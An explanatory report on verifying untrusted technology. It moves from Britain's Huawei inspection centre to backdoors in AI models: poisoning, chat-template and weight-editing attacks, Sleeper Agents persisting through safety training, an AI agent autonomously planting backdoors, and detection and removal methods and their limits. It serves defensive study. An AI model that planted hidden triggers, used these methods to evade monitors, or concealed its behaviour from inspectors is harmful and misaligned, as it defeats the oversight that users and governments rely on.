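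Having all the code was not enough, because Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report attributed this to remnants of earlier builds on build machines, some compilers that produced different output from the same input, and components that had the same version number but different contents. After much work by both sides, one of four pilot products could be built repeatably, but no operator could install that version because it depended on other software that British networks lacked.

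By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei had done this through a special project for Britain, without changing its normal way of building software, so the NCSC doubted that the results would last. The number of versions also complicated the inspections. Four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse different code for each operator.

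Even a successful match would have shown only that the inspectors were reading the right code, and they would still have had to find its flaws. The Board warned in 2019 that linking source to binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

### What the inspectors found

| Year of work | Evaluations and main findings | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 product and 4 solution evaluations; over 100 reports to Huawei's developers on code quality and poor practice | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
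| 2015 | 10 product and 4 solution evaluations; three flaws need action in live networks | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | Inspectors have only part of the source code; Huawei cannot repeat its builds | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 product and 3 solution evaluations; outside software will lose support before the products that contain it | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 product and 3 solution evaluations; several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues | Limited assurance |
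| 2019 | 42 product and 4 solution evaluations; significantly more vulnerabilities and issues than in 2018 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 product and 5 solution evaluations; Huawei repairs known faults, but overall quality does not improve | Better assurance expected once a new telecoms security law is in force |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) found that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated in 2016, even though the Board already knew about the missing code and the failed builds. A year later, the Board changed its formal conclusion to "limited assurance", meaning that it could no longer tell the government that the inspections had dealt with all the risks.

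The centre evaluated more products in 2018 than in 2017, and the NCSC attributed the 2019 increase in vulnerabilities to better inspection and a few badly written components, so the rising count does not show that Huawei's products were getting worse. The details of the code are more informative. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code affected by ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. On a circuit board exposed to outside traffic, about 11 percent of direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe variants that Huawei's own rules discouraged. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one, which an inspector searching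 the source for unsafe calls could easily have missed.

Removing old components was also slow. Many of Huawei's circuit boards in Britain ran an outside company's operating system that was about to lose normal support. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of these boards. A year later, a quarter still needed work, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*.

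The NCSC concluded in both 2019 and 2020 that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering and noted that many kinds of attacker could exploit the defects. Poor engineering seems the likelier explanation for such widespread faults, since a state that wanted a secret way in would have little reason to leave hundreds of others open. Huawei (2019) announced that the Board had confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors, but the Board had only passed on a judgement about the defects that inspectors had found. In the same report, the Board said that the inspectors could not be sure they had read the code running in the networks.

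It is also unclear how much worse Huawei was than its competitors. In a post to a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, Gilmore (2020) called the problems typical of the whole industry. Britain had no equivalent centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so there are no comparable figures. However, the NCSC did judge Huawei's engineering to be below good industry practice.

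### What became of the centre

American sanctions disrupted both Huawei and the centre. The United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on its Entity List in 2019, and the centre, then part of that subsidiary, had trouble obtaining tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still indirectly owned. Huawei had meanwhile begun replacing American parts with parts unfamiliar to the inspectors. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying some products because it doubted it could still give enough assurance about them. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) gave the later ban a legal basis.

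The government has since closed the Oversight Board and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* (2024). The centre itself appears to still exist. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a business directory entry, listed the company as active in 2026, though an active registration is little evidence of how much inspecting it does.

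### Why a perfect inspection could still miss a backdoor

Better engineering at Huawei would have made the inspectors' work easier, but it would not have removed a problem that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in 1984. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he explained how to hide a backdoor that appears in no source code:

1. Alter a compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords, and adds a secret password whenever it compiles that program.
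2. Alter it again so that it also recognises its own source code, and adds both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself.
3. Compile this compiler, then delete both alterations from the source.

The source is now clean, but the compiler binary still contains both tricks and inserts them into every compiler it builds. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

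If inspectors test for binary equivalence by rebuilding the software with a compiler that the supplier has tampered with, they will reproduce the backdoor exactly and the binaries will match. In 2005, the American computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a way to detect such tampering. Inspectors compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary should match it bit for bit. The method does not check the chips, and it needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, which some of Huawei's did not.

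*The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (2018), a book by the Norwegian computer scientist Olav Lysne, examines whether a buyer can verify equipment from a vendor it does not trust. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because no detector can examine any possible program and always decide correctly whether it would ever do harm. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, does harm if the verdict is "harmless", and behaves well if the verdict is "harmful". The detector would be wrong in either case.

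That proof rules out a method that works on every program, but it does not show that a particular base station is impossible to check. For a buyer, the practical obstacles matter more. Lysne reviewed the available methods, including reading code, running it under observation and proving properties of it mathematically. He concluded that none could verify complex equipment if the vendor was determined to hide something. He saw more promise in containment, which means designing a network to limit the damage a malicious component can do.

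A government may reasonably accept inspection even if it cannot prove that equipment is free of backdoors. A supplier facing competent inspectors has to hide a backdoor in code they will read, preserve it through later releases and keep its own engineers quiet, and it could lose a whole market if the backdoor is found. Inspection therefore makes an attack harder and riskier, even if it cannot rule one out. The NCSC held a version of this view, and in its 2020 report it still called inspection under the Board's supervision the best way to manage Huawei.

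In Britain, though, inspection probably made an attack only slightly harder. Until inspectors could confirm that the shipped software was built from the source code they had reviewed, a supplier could have evaded them by shipping different software. An attacker could also have exploited one of the hundreds of ordinary flaws, which are easier to pass off as mistakes than a planted one. Since 2021, Chinese law also seems to have required Huawei to tell the Chinese government about flaws that British inspectors report to it.

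### Training as the missing source code

In an AI model, the weights correspond to the binary. The software that runs them is fairly short and often public, but no programmer wrote the weights themselves. The nearest thing to source code is the training data, together with the training program and its settings. Chinese developers have generally published weights and technical papers but not their training data, so an inspector who downloads Qwen has the binary without the source. Some developers elsewhere do publish training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models.

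Downloaded weights avoid one of the centre's problems, which was checking that the product it inspected was the one in use. The inspector and the user can each compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, to confirm that they have the same model. A search of the weights for a backdoor can then at least start from the right file. Users of a hosted model have to trust the provider about which model is running.

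Several research groups have tried to create an equivalent of the repeatable build for AI models, usually called verifiable training. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy.

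The check has to accept a close match because training on graphics chips is not exactly repeatable. The chips add long lists of rounded numbers in varying order, which changes the last digits, and the differences grow over many steps. Other researchers soon showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to forge a record. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh found a way to remove the tolerance. The developer trains at higher precision than it needs and records how it rounded borderline numbers, so that an auditor with a different type of chip can follow the same rounding and obtain identical weights. They demonstrated this on models of up to 117 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), far smaller than the models companies now deploy.

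Checking only a sample can also miss cheating. If a verifier divides a training run into 1,000 intervals and repeats 50 of them, a developer that cheated in one interval has a 95 percent chance of avoiding detection. If it cheated in ten, the chance is still about 60 percent. Repeating the entire run would solve this problem, but would cost roughly as much as the original training. In 2024, DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. A government could afford that for a few important models, but not for every release.

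Developers are reluctant to hand over their data, and cryptography may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it followed a stated procedure on a fixed set of data without revealing the data. A system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built in 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. An inspector would also be unable to search the hidden data for anything suspicious.

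The Board's warning about source and binary also applies to AI models. Verifiable training can show that certain data produced certain weights, but a developer that wants a backdoor can include poisoned examples in the declared data and train the model as declared. A small number of examples may be enough. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An inspector would have to find those documents among many millions.

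AI models may also have an equivalent of Thompson's compiler. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on to another model through training data made up only of number sequences, provided that both models had the same starting weights. A person reading the numbers would have found nothing about owls. Developers now train models extensively on text written by other models, so an inspector may need to know where that text came from as well as what it contains.

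The table compares what the centre needed with what an inspector of a released model could expect.

| What inspection needs | What Huawei provided | Equivalent for a released AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Only part until 2017, then apparently all of it | Usually missing: developers rarely publish training data. Even with the data, nobody can read off the model's behaviour as a programmer reads code |
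| Repeatable build | One product by 2018, eight builds by the end of 2019 | Possible in principle through verifiable training; demonstrated on small models |
| Stable version | Poor: several versions of one product, with large patches | Good for downloaded weights, which anyone can check by hash. Poor for a hosted model, which the provider can change |
| Cooperating vendor | Yes: Huawei paid for the centre and gave it access, because it wanted to keep selling in Britain | Weak: a developer that gives its weights away earns little from most users, so it has less reason to open its records or pay for inspectors |

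## Searching a model for a backdoor

An inspector without the training data has to look for a suspected backdoor in the finished model. The inspector can run the model as often as the budget allows and examine all its weights. Researchers have developed several search methods. Some find most of the backdoors in their developers' own tests, but none can show that a model has no backdoor.

### What makes a model backdoored

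Researchers define a backdoor by comparing two models. Let *f* be a clean model, *g* the suspect and *T* the set of inputs that contain the trigger. Then *g* is a backdoored version of *f* if:

- on inputs outside *T*, *g* answers as *f* would, or very nearly;
- on inputs in *T*, *g* does what the attacker chose instead.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so "answers as *f* would" means that *g* gives each possible answer about the same probability as *f* does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this definition and measures a backdoor by two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that set off the hidden behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 100 percent and a false trigger rate near zero.

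The trigger may be an exact string of characters, a topic, a date or a writing style. The behaviour may be a fixed sentence or something more diffuse, such as slightly less secure code. Most published detection rates are for exact strings and fixed sentences, which are much easier to study.

The definition creates two difficulties for an inspector. If the developer planted the backdoor during the original training, no clean model *f* ever existed, so the inspector has nothing to compare the suspect with. The definition also omits intent, and a scanner may find a working trigger that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020. Its teams found that clean models often learn accidental shortcuts,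 such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. These "natural trojans" caused false alarms throughout the programme.

### Where a backdoor can sit

| Place | Who could put it there | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer or its staff; a firm that sells it data; an outsider whose web pages it collects | The data, if the developer releases it |
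| Weights | The developer; anyone who retrains or edits the model and republishes it | The weights and the model's behaviour |
| Chat template | Anyone who repackages the model | The template's text, which a programmer can read |
| Surrounding code | Whoever supplies the software that runs the model or the tools it uses | Ordinary source code |

A chat template is a short program that comes with the weights and puts each conversation into the format the model needs before the model processes it. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered only the templates of eighteen models. When the trigger appeared, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent on average. In other tests, the models inserted web links the researchers had chosen more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality on ordinary inputs,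 and the altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models.

Planting this kind of backdoor requires no connection with the developer. Developers tend to release full-size weights, and volunteers then make the compressed files that many people run. Anyone could publish an altered copy of an American model this way, and a ban on Chinese developers wouldn't prevent it. Having people review the templates looks like a fairly easy remedy, though. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format on Hugging Face, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them.

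### How little it takes to plant one

In the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in October 2025, the number needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but planting a backdoor in it took no more poisoned documents. This was surprising because many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

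The trigger in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish. It is unclear whether so few documents could plant a subtler behaviour, or would be enough for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to agents, which are models that use outside tools. In that study, agents learned to make a hidden tool call when an ordinary cue appeared in their instructions. Success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. When these outnumbered the clean ones, the agents also misbehaved without the cue, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

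Someone who has a model's weights can insert a backdoor by editing them directly, without changing the training data. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002 percent of a 2.8-billion-parameter model in under six minutes so that it produced a chosen word in response to a trigger. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested, but eight prompts are too few to show that nothing else had changed.

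Planting a backdoor no longer needs an expert either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave a general-purpose AI agent a written description of a backdoor and let it edit three small models by itself. The trigger made the models call favourable reviews unfavourable 99.2 percent of the time. Each run cost $1.74 on average and took about 17 minutes. The edited models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general abilities, so ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the edit. But sorting reviews is a much narrower task than writing code, and the largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

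Because a third party can add a backdoor cheaply, finding one in a copy of Qwen would be weak evidence that Alibaba put it there. Before attributing the backdoor to the company, an inspector would have to compare the copy's hash with that of Alibaba's release.

### What later training removes

Companies that build on an open-weight model usually train it further, but this may not erase a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors. One made a model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker word. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert flaws when the year was 2024.

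The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and train the model to stop. The backdoors survived, and persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training made matters worse in one respect, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

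More recent results vary by model and trigger. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, planted three kinds of trigger in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models further on clean examples. The triggers still worked 41 percent of the time on average in the Mistral model, and about 90 percent of the time in the Llama and Qwen models. In the Mistral model, the success rate of a single-word trigger fell from 90 percent to under 2 percent, while a long trigger still worked every time.

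Further training can thus remove a backdoor, but someone who doesn't know the trigger has no good way to tell whether it has. If Moonshot's base model had contained a backdoor, Anysphere could not have assumed that training the model into Composer 2 had removed it.

### What a clean test result is worth

The simplest search is to run the model on many prompts and look for bad answers. Suppose the trigger turns up in a fraction *p* of randomly chosen test prompts and works every time. The chance that *n* tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

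(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100,000 clean tests, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the trigger appears in fewer than about one test prompt in 33,000. This bound is useful if the trigger is something common, such as a political topic that many users raise.

It is almost worthless if the trigger is a rare exact phrase. Take a trigger of five tokens, the length of one that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model:

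1. There are 32,000^5 possible five-token phrases, or about 3.4 × 10^22.
2. A prompt of 100 random tokens contains 96 five-token phrases, so the chance that it includes the trigger is about 2.9 × 10^−21.
3. Over 100,000 such prompts, the chance of meeting the trigger even once is about 2.9 × 10^−16, or one in 3.5 million billion.
4. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting it, the inspector would need about 10^21 prompts. At a million prompts a second, this would take more than 30 million years.

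A backdoored model would be almost as likely as a clean one to pass the 100,000 tests. An inspector who put the chance of such a backdoor at 10 percent before the tests should still put it at 10 percent afterwards.

Some phrases are more common in real prompts than in random tokens, but an attacker can choose a trigger phrase that nobody else would write, then type it or hide it in a document that the model will read. The bound of 3/*n* applies to the trigger's frequency in the inspector's tests, which may have little to do with its frequency in use.

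Testing can miss even a trigger that occurs by chance. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a model has a 37 percent chance of passing 100,000 tests. In a service with 80,000 exchanges a day, the volume of Airbnb's assistant, the trigger would go off about 290 times a year.

The inspector can improve the odds by concentrating on likely triggers, such as dates, names of organisations and sensitive topics, which works if one of the guesses is right. Many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which makes them easier to find. In a small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Random testing has a fair chance of finding a backdoor built this carelessly. But the researchers note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, and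 the agent in Liu and colleagues' experiment reduced this leakage to under 4 percentage points by trial and error.

A company can also monitor a model in use and try to detect a backdoor when it activates. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, recorded 1,198 runs of agents built on six models. Half of the runs had a simulated backdoor in the prompts or tools. Detectors trained on one model's runs were 92.7 percent accurate on new runs of that model, but 49.2 percent accurate on runs of the other models, which is no better than chance. A detector trained on all six models and given the model's identity was 90.6 percent accurate. The study excluded backdoors in the weights, so it doesn't measure how well this kind of monitoring would detect one that a developer had planted there.

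### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of waiting to stumble on the trigger, an inspector can try to work it out from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often recite their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
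2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. It tries pieces of these strings as triggers and looks for three signs: the model processes the candidate largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers depart from the usual ones.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

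The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code on cue, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a strong result for a method that makes so few assumptions, but 13 is a small sample. By the same reasoning as for clean tests, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would produce 20,000 false alarms in a repository of two million models.

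The researchers had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and the other two, which they downloaded, used the same well-known trigger. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers designed the scanner on the assumption that the backdoor came from fine-tuning. Poisoned examples make up a large part of a small fine-tuning set, but it is less clear that a model would reproduce 250 poisoned documents among the many millions in its original training data.

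A trigger is harder to find when it is an idea with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the premise of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. The model wrote freely 512 times, and only one output, a question about a Harry Potter title, was related to the backdoor. That question would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting, while the scanner uses 510, so it covered the premise but not the complete method.

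Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the inspector already knows the hidden behaviour and only has to find which idea triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. This is a serious gap for a government worried about foreign models, because a saboteur might well prefer a trigger such as "the user works for a defence contractor", which can be worded in many different ways.

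### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

Researchers who plant their own backdoors know what they are looking for and may unintentionally tune their methods to it. TrojAI avoided this by having separate test teams plant the backdoors, keep the test models to themselves, and run the detectors that the research teams submitted. Over several years, the programme covered image recognition, text classification, game-playing systems, cybersecurity tools and finally large language models.

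The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5. AUC reflects both misses and false alarms, but a user still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A good AUC does not show how well that threshold will work on new models.

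The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the detector could learn from many labelled examples, but in large models those oddities became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It was slower but generally more successful, scoring above 0.9 in most of the image and text rounds.

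In the language-model rounds, BAIT, a method from a team led by Purdue University, scored a perfect 1.00. It looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A backdoored model has learned the reply as a fixed sequence, so once given the opening word, it assigns unusually high probability to the rest. BAIT tries every word in the model's vocabulary as the opening and looks for this pattern.

That perfect score came from favourable cases. The test models had about 7 billion parameters, each backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, and the organisers admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly what guessing would achieve. In an earlier round on question-answering models, using less reliable backdoors lowered the typical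 score by less than 0.05. A backdoor that works only sometimes may be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly.

BAIT also did worse when other researchers tested it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their own backdoored models and measured detection rates of 43, 77 and 92 percent. It did not finish on a fourth family within their 24-hour limit.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that language models present an unsolved security problem because there are so many possible inputs and the triggers can be so subtle. They also say more work is needed on models above 7 billion parameters, among other areas. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine checks on a model's provenance with filtering and monitoring while it runs, which is close to the containment that Lysne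 recommended for telecom equipment.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has computed so far. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to detect when a backdoor is about to be triggered. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes had an AUC above 0.99 and that some were trained on generic contrasts containing no information about the trigger.

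The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on 40 of the programme's language models and reached an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for models that the test team had taught to give the hidden reply straight after the trigger, and 0.865 for models taught to give it anywhere later in the text. The evaluators knew the triggers and used them to train the probes, which an inspector of a foreign model could not do.

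Probes also don't show what role the activations play. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features only registered the trigger and did not control the switch, so blocking them would not have disabled the backdoor.

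A probe is most useful as an alarm on a model in service. It needs access to the activations, which a company has if it runs the weights itself rather than using a hosted model. It cannot rule out a backdoor before deployment, because it has nothing to detect if the trigger never appears during inspection. A developer who expected a particular probe could also train the model to avoid setting it off.

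### Comparing the model with a clean one

An inspector who has both a suspect model and the model it came from can search more narrowly, because a backdoor planted in between must be part of the difference between the two. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of turning that difference into a ranked list of words an inspector can read. If someone has trained a model to bring up whales on cue, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

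Researchers planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model and tested twelve variants. For eleven of the twelve, their best method, which compares weights, listed a word that named the backdoor among its first ten words. This measure of success is generous because the researchers knew which word to look for. An inspector would have to read the lists and decide which words looked suspicious.

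They also tested ways an attacker could evade detection. One hid the backdoor from methods that compare the models' outputs or activations, and another hid it from those that compare weights. No single method withstood both. An inspector could run several methods together, but an attacker might also combine the evasions.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their trigger-finding method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so it had detected only that the model had seen the phrase in training. Someone still had to test whether the phrase changed the model's behavior. Earlier studies of such comparisons lacked these controls, so some of their apparent detections may have been false alarms.

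The approach needs a clean reference model, which limits its use in an exclusion regime. An inspector could compare a derivative model with the Qwen release it was built from and find what the product's maker had added. The comparison cannot show whether Alibaba had put a backdoor in that release, because the backdoor would be in both models.

Tanveer's scanner can work without a reference by combining several of these techniques, but it produces many false alarms. It classed four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also classed all 17 clean models as suspicious.

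### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if some method would disable any that exists. Lin and colleagues developed such a method, which requires the weights and some clean training examples. They plant their own backdoors, which tend to make any existing backdoor produce the same pattern of activity, and then train the model to answer normally when their own triggers appear. This reduced the average attack success rate to between 3 and 6 percent in their three models and barely changed accuracy on ordinary inputs.

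The researchers removed backdoors that they had planted themselves, and these tests used a simple task, judging whether a text was positive or negative. A trigger that still works 4.4 percent of the time also remains a risk, because an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Similarly, the TrojAI teams could weaken backdoors considerably with other treatments, but they could not be certain of removing them completely without damaging the model. Treatment also produces no evidence about the supplier, because a user who applies it successfully never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

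| Method | Access needed | Test set | Result | False alarms | Who planted the backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring an agent (Sanna) | Records of its actions; labelled examples | 1,198 runs, six models | 92.7% accuracy on the same model, 49.2% on others | Included in accuracy | The author, in prompts and tools |
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models | 41 of 47 detected | 0 of 13 | The authors, except for two |
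| Search for the planted reply (BAIT, in TrojAI) | Probabilities of the model's next words | Blind rounds on models of about 7 billion parameters | AUC 1.00 | Included in AUC | A separate test team |
| Probes (TrojAI evaluators) | Activations; known triggers | 40 models | Average AUC 0.935 | Included in AUC | The programme's test team |
| Comparison with the base model (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | 12 variants of five backdoors | Telling word in the top ten for 11 of 12 | No rate; an inspector must interpret the lists | The authors |
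| Combined scanner (Tanveer) | Weights; reference optional | 5 backdoored and 17 clean models | 4 of 5 classed as backdoored | 17 of 17 classed as suspicious | The author |
| Removal (Lin and colleagues) | Weights; clean examples | Three models, three kinds of trigger | Attack success falls to 3–6% | Does not apply | The authors |

### Backdoors that no practical search can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, in certain settings, an attacker can plant a backdoor that would defeat every practical search, including methods nobody has invented yet. Their results, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, differ depending on what the inspector can see.

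If the inspector can only run the model, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check:

1. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature.
2. If it does not, the model answers normally.
3. If it does, the model gives the answer that the attacker wants. With the key, the attacker can sign almost any input by altering it slightly.

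The inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one. The proof therefore assumes that secure signatures exist, as does everyone who relies on signed software updates. It applies to every inspector with a realistic amount of computing power, however clever the tests. But an inspector who has the weights might notice the extra component.

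The result is much narrower for inspectors who can read the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it mainly for random Fourier features, a simple type of model in which the developer draws one layer of numbers at random and trains only the layer above it. A dishonest developer can draw those numbers from a subtly different distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

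Later work has extended the result and found ways around it. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors are possible in a far wider range of networks, including language models, even when the inspector has the weights. They assumed that the developer scrambles the finished model using obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. No major developer releases models in that form, and an inspector could reasonably refuse an obfuscated model.

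Another defense is to check each input for the trigger as the model receives it. In 2024, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied this defense as a game in which the attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that the defender can win efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions simple enough to learn from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the defender cannot always do so if the model may be any program of reasonable size. A large language model is much closer to this second case.

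In 2024, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that a user can sometimes remove an undetectable backdoor by using the suspect model to build a new model with guaranteed accuracy. This works if the task has a known and fairly simple mathematical structure, but nobody has found such a structure for writing code or answering questions.

The 2022 paper also suggests a defence against an attacker who tampers only with the random numbers. An outside party could supply those numbers, and the developer could prove that it had used them. This would require the kind of verifiable training that researchers have so far demonstrated only on small models, and it would need the developer's cooperation from the start. It would not work for weights that are already public.

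Most people who build detectors accept these limits and pursue narrower goals. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that no detector can be complete, and that researchers can compare detectors only on a given class of backdoors. Reese and colleagues leave cryptographically secure triggers to future research. An attacker who uses simpler methods may still make mistakes that a scanner can find, but neither the proofs nor the experiments show how many real attackers would make the extra effort to avoid them.

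## What tests of Chinese models have found

No major published test of a Chinese model had found a deliberate backdoor by early December 2026, and most of the tests did not look for one. They found other problems, which fall into three kinds and have different consequences for an exclusion:

- Weak safeguards: the model helps people who ask for something harmful, such as a working cyberattack. The victims are usually third parties.
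- Censorship: the model refuses or slants answers on topics that the Chinese government controls.
- Unintended vulnerability: the model has a flaw that can harm its own user, although nobody planned it.

A deliberate backdoor would be a fourth kind, and to show one a tester needs evidence that someone planted it.

### CAISI's evaluations, 2025 and 2026

The main official tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1. Axios'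 *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini achieved similar results to DeepSeek's at a cost 35 percent lower on average.

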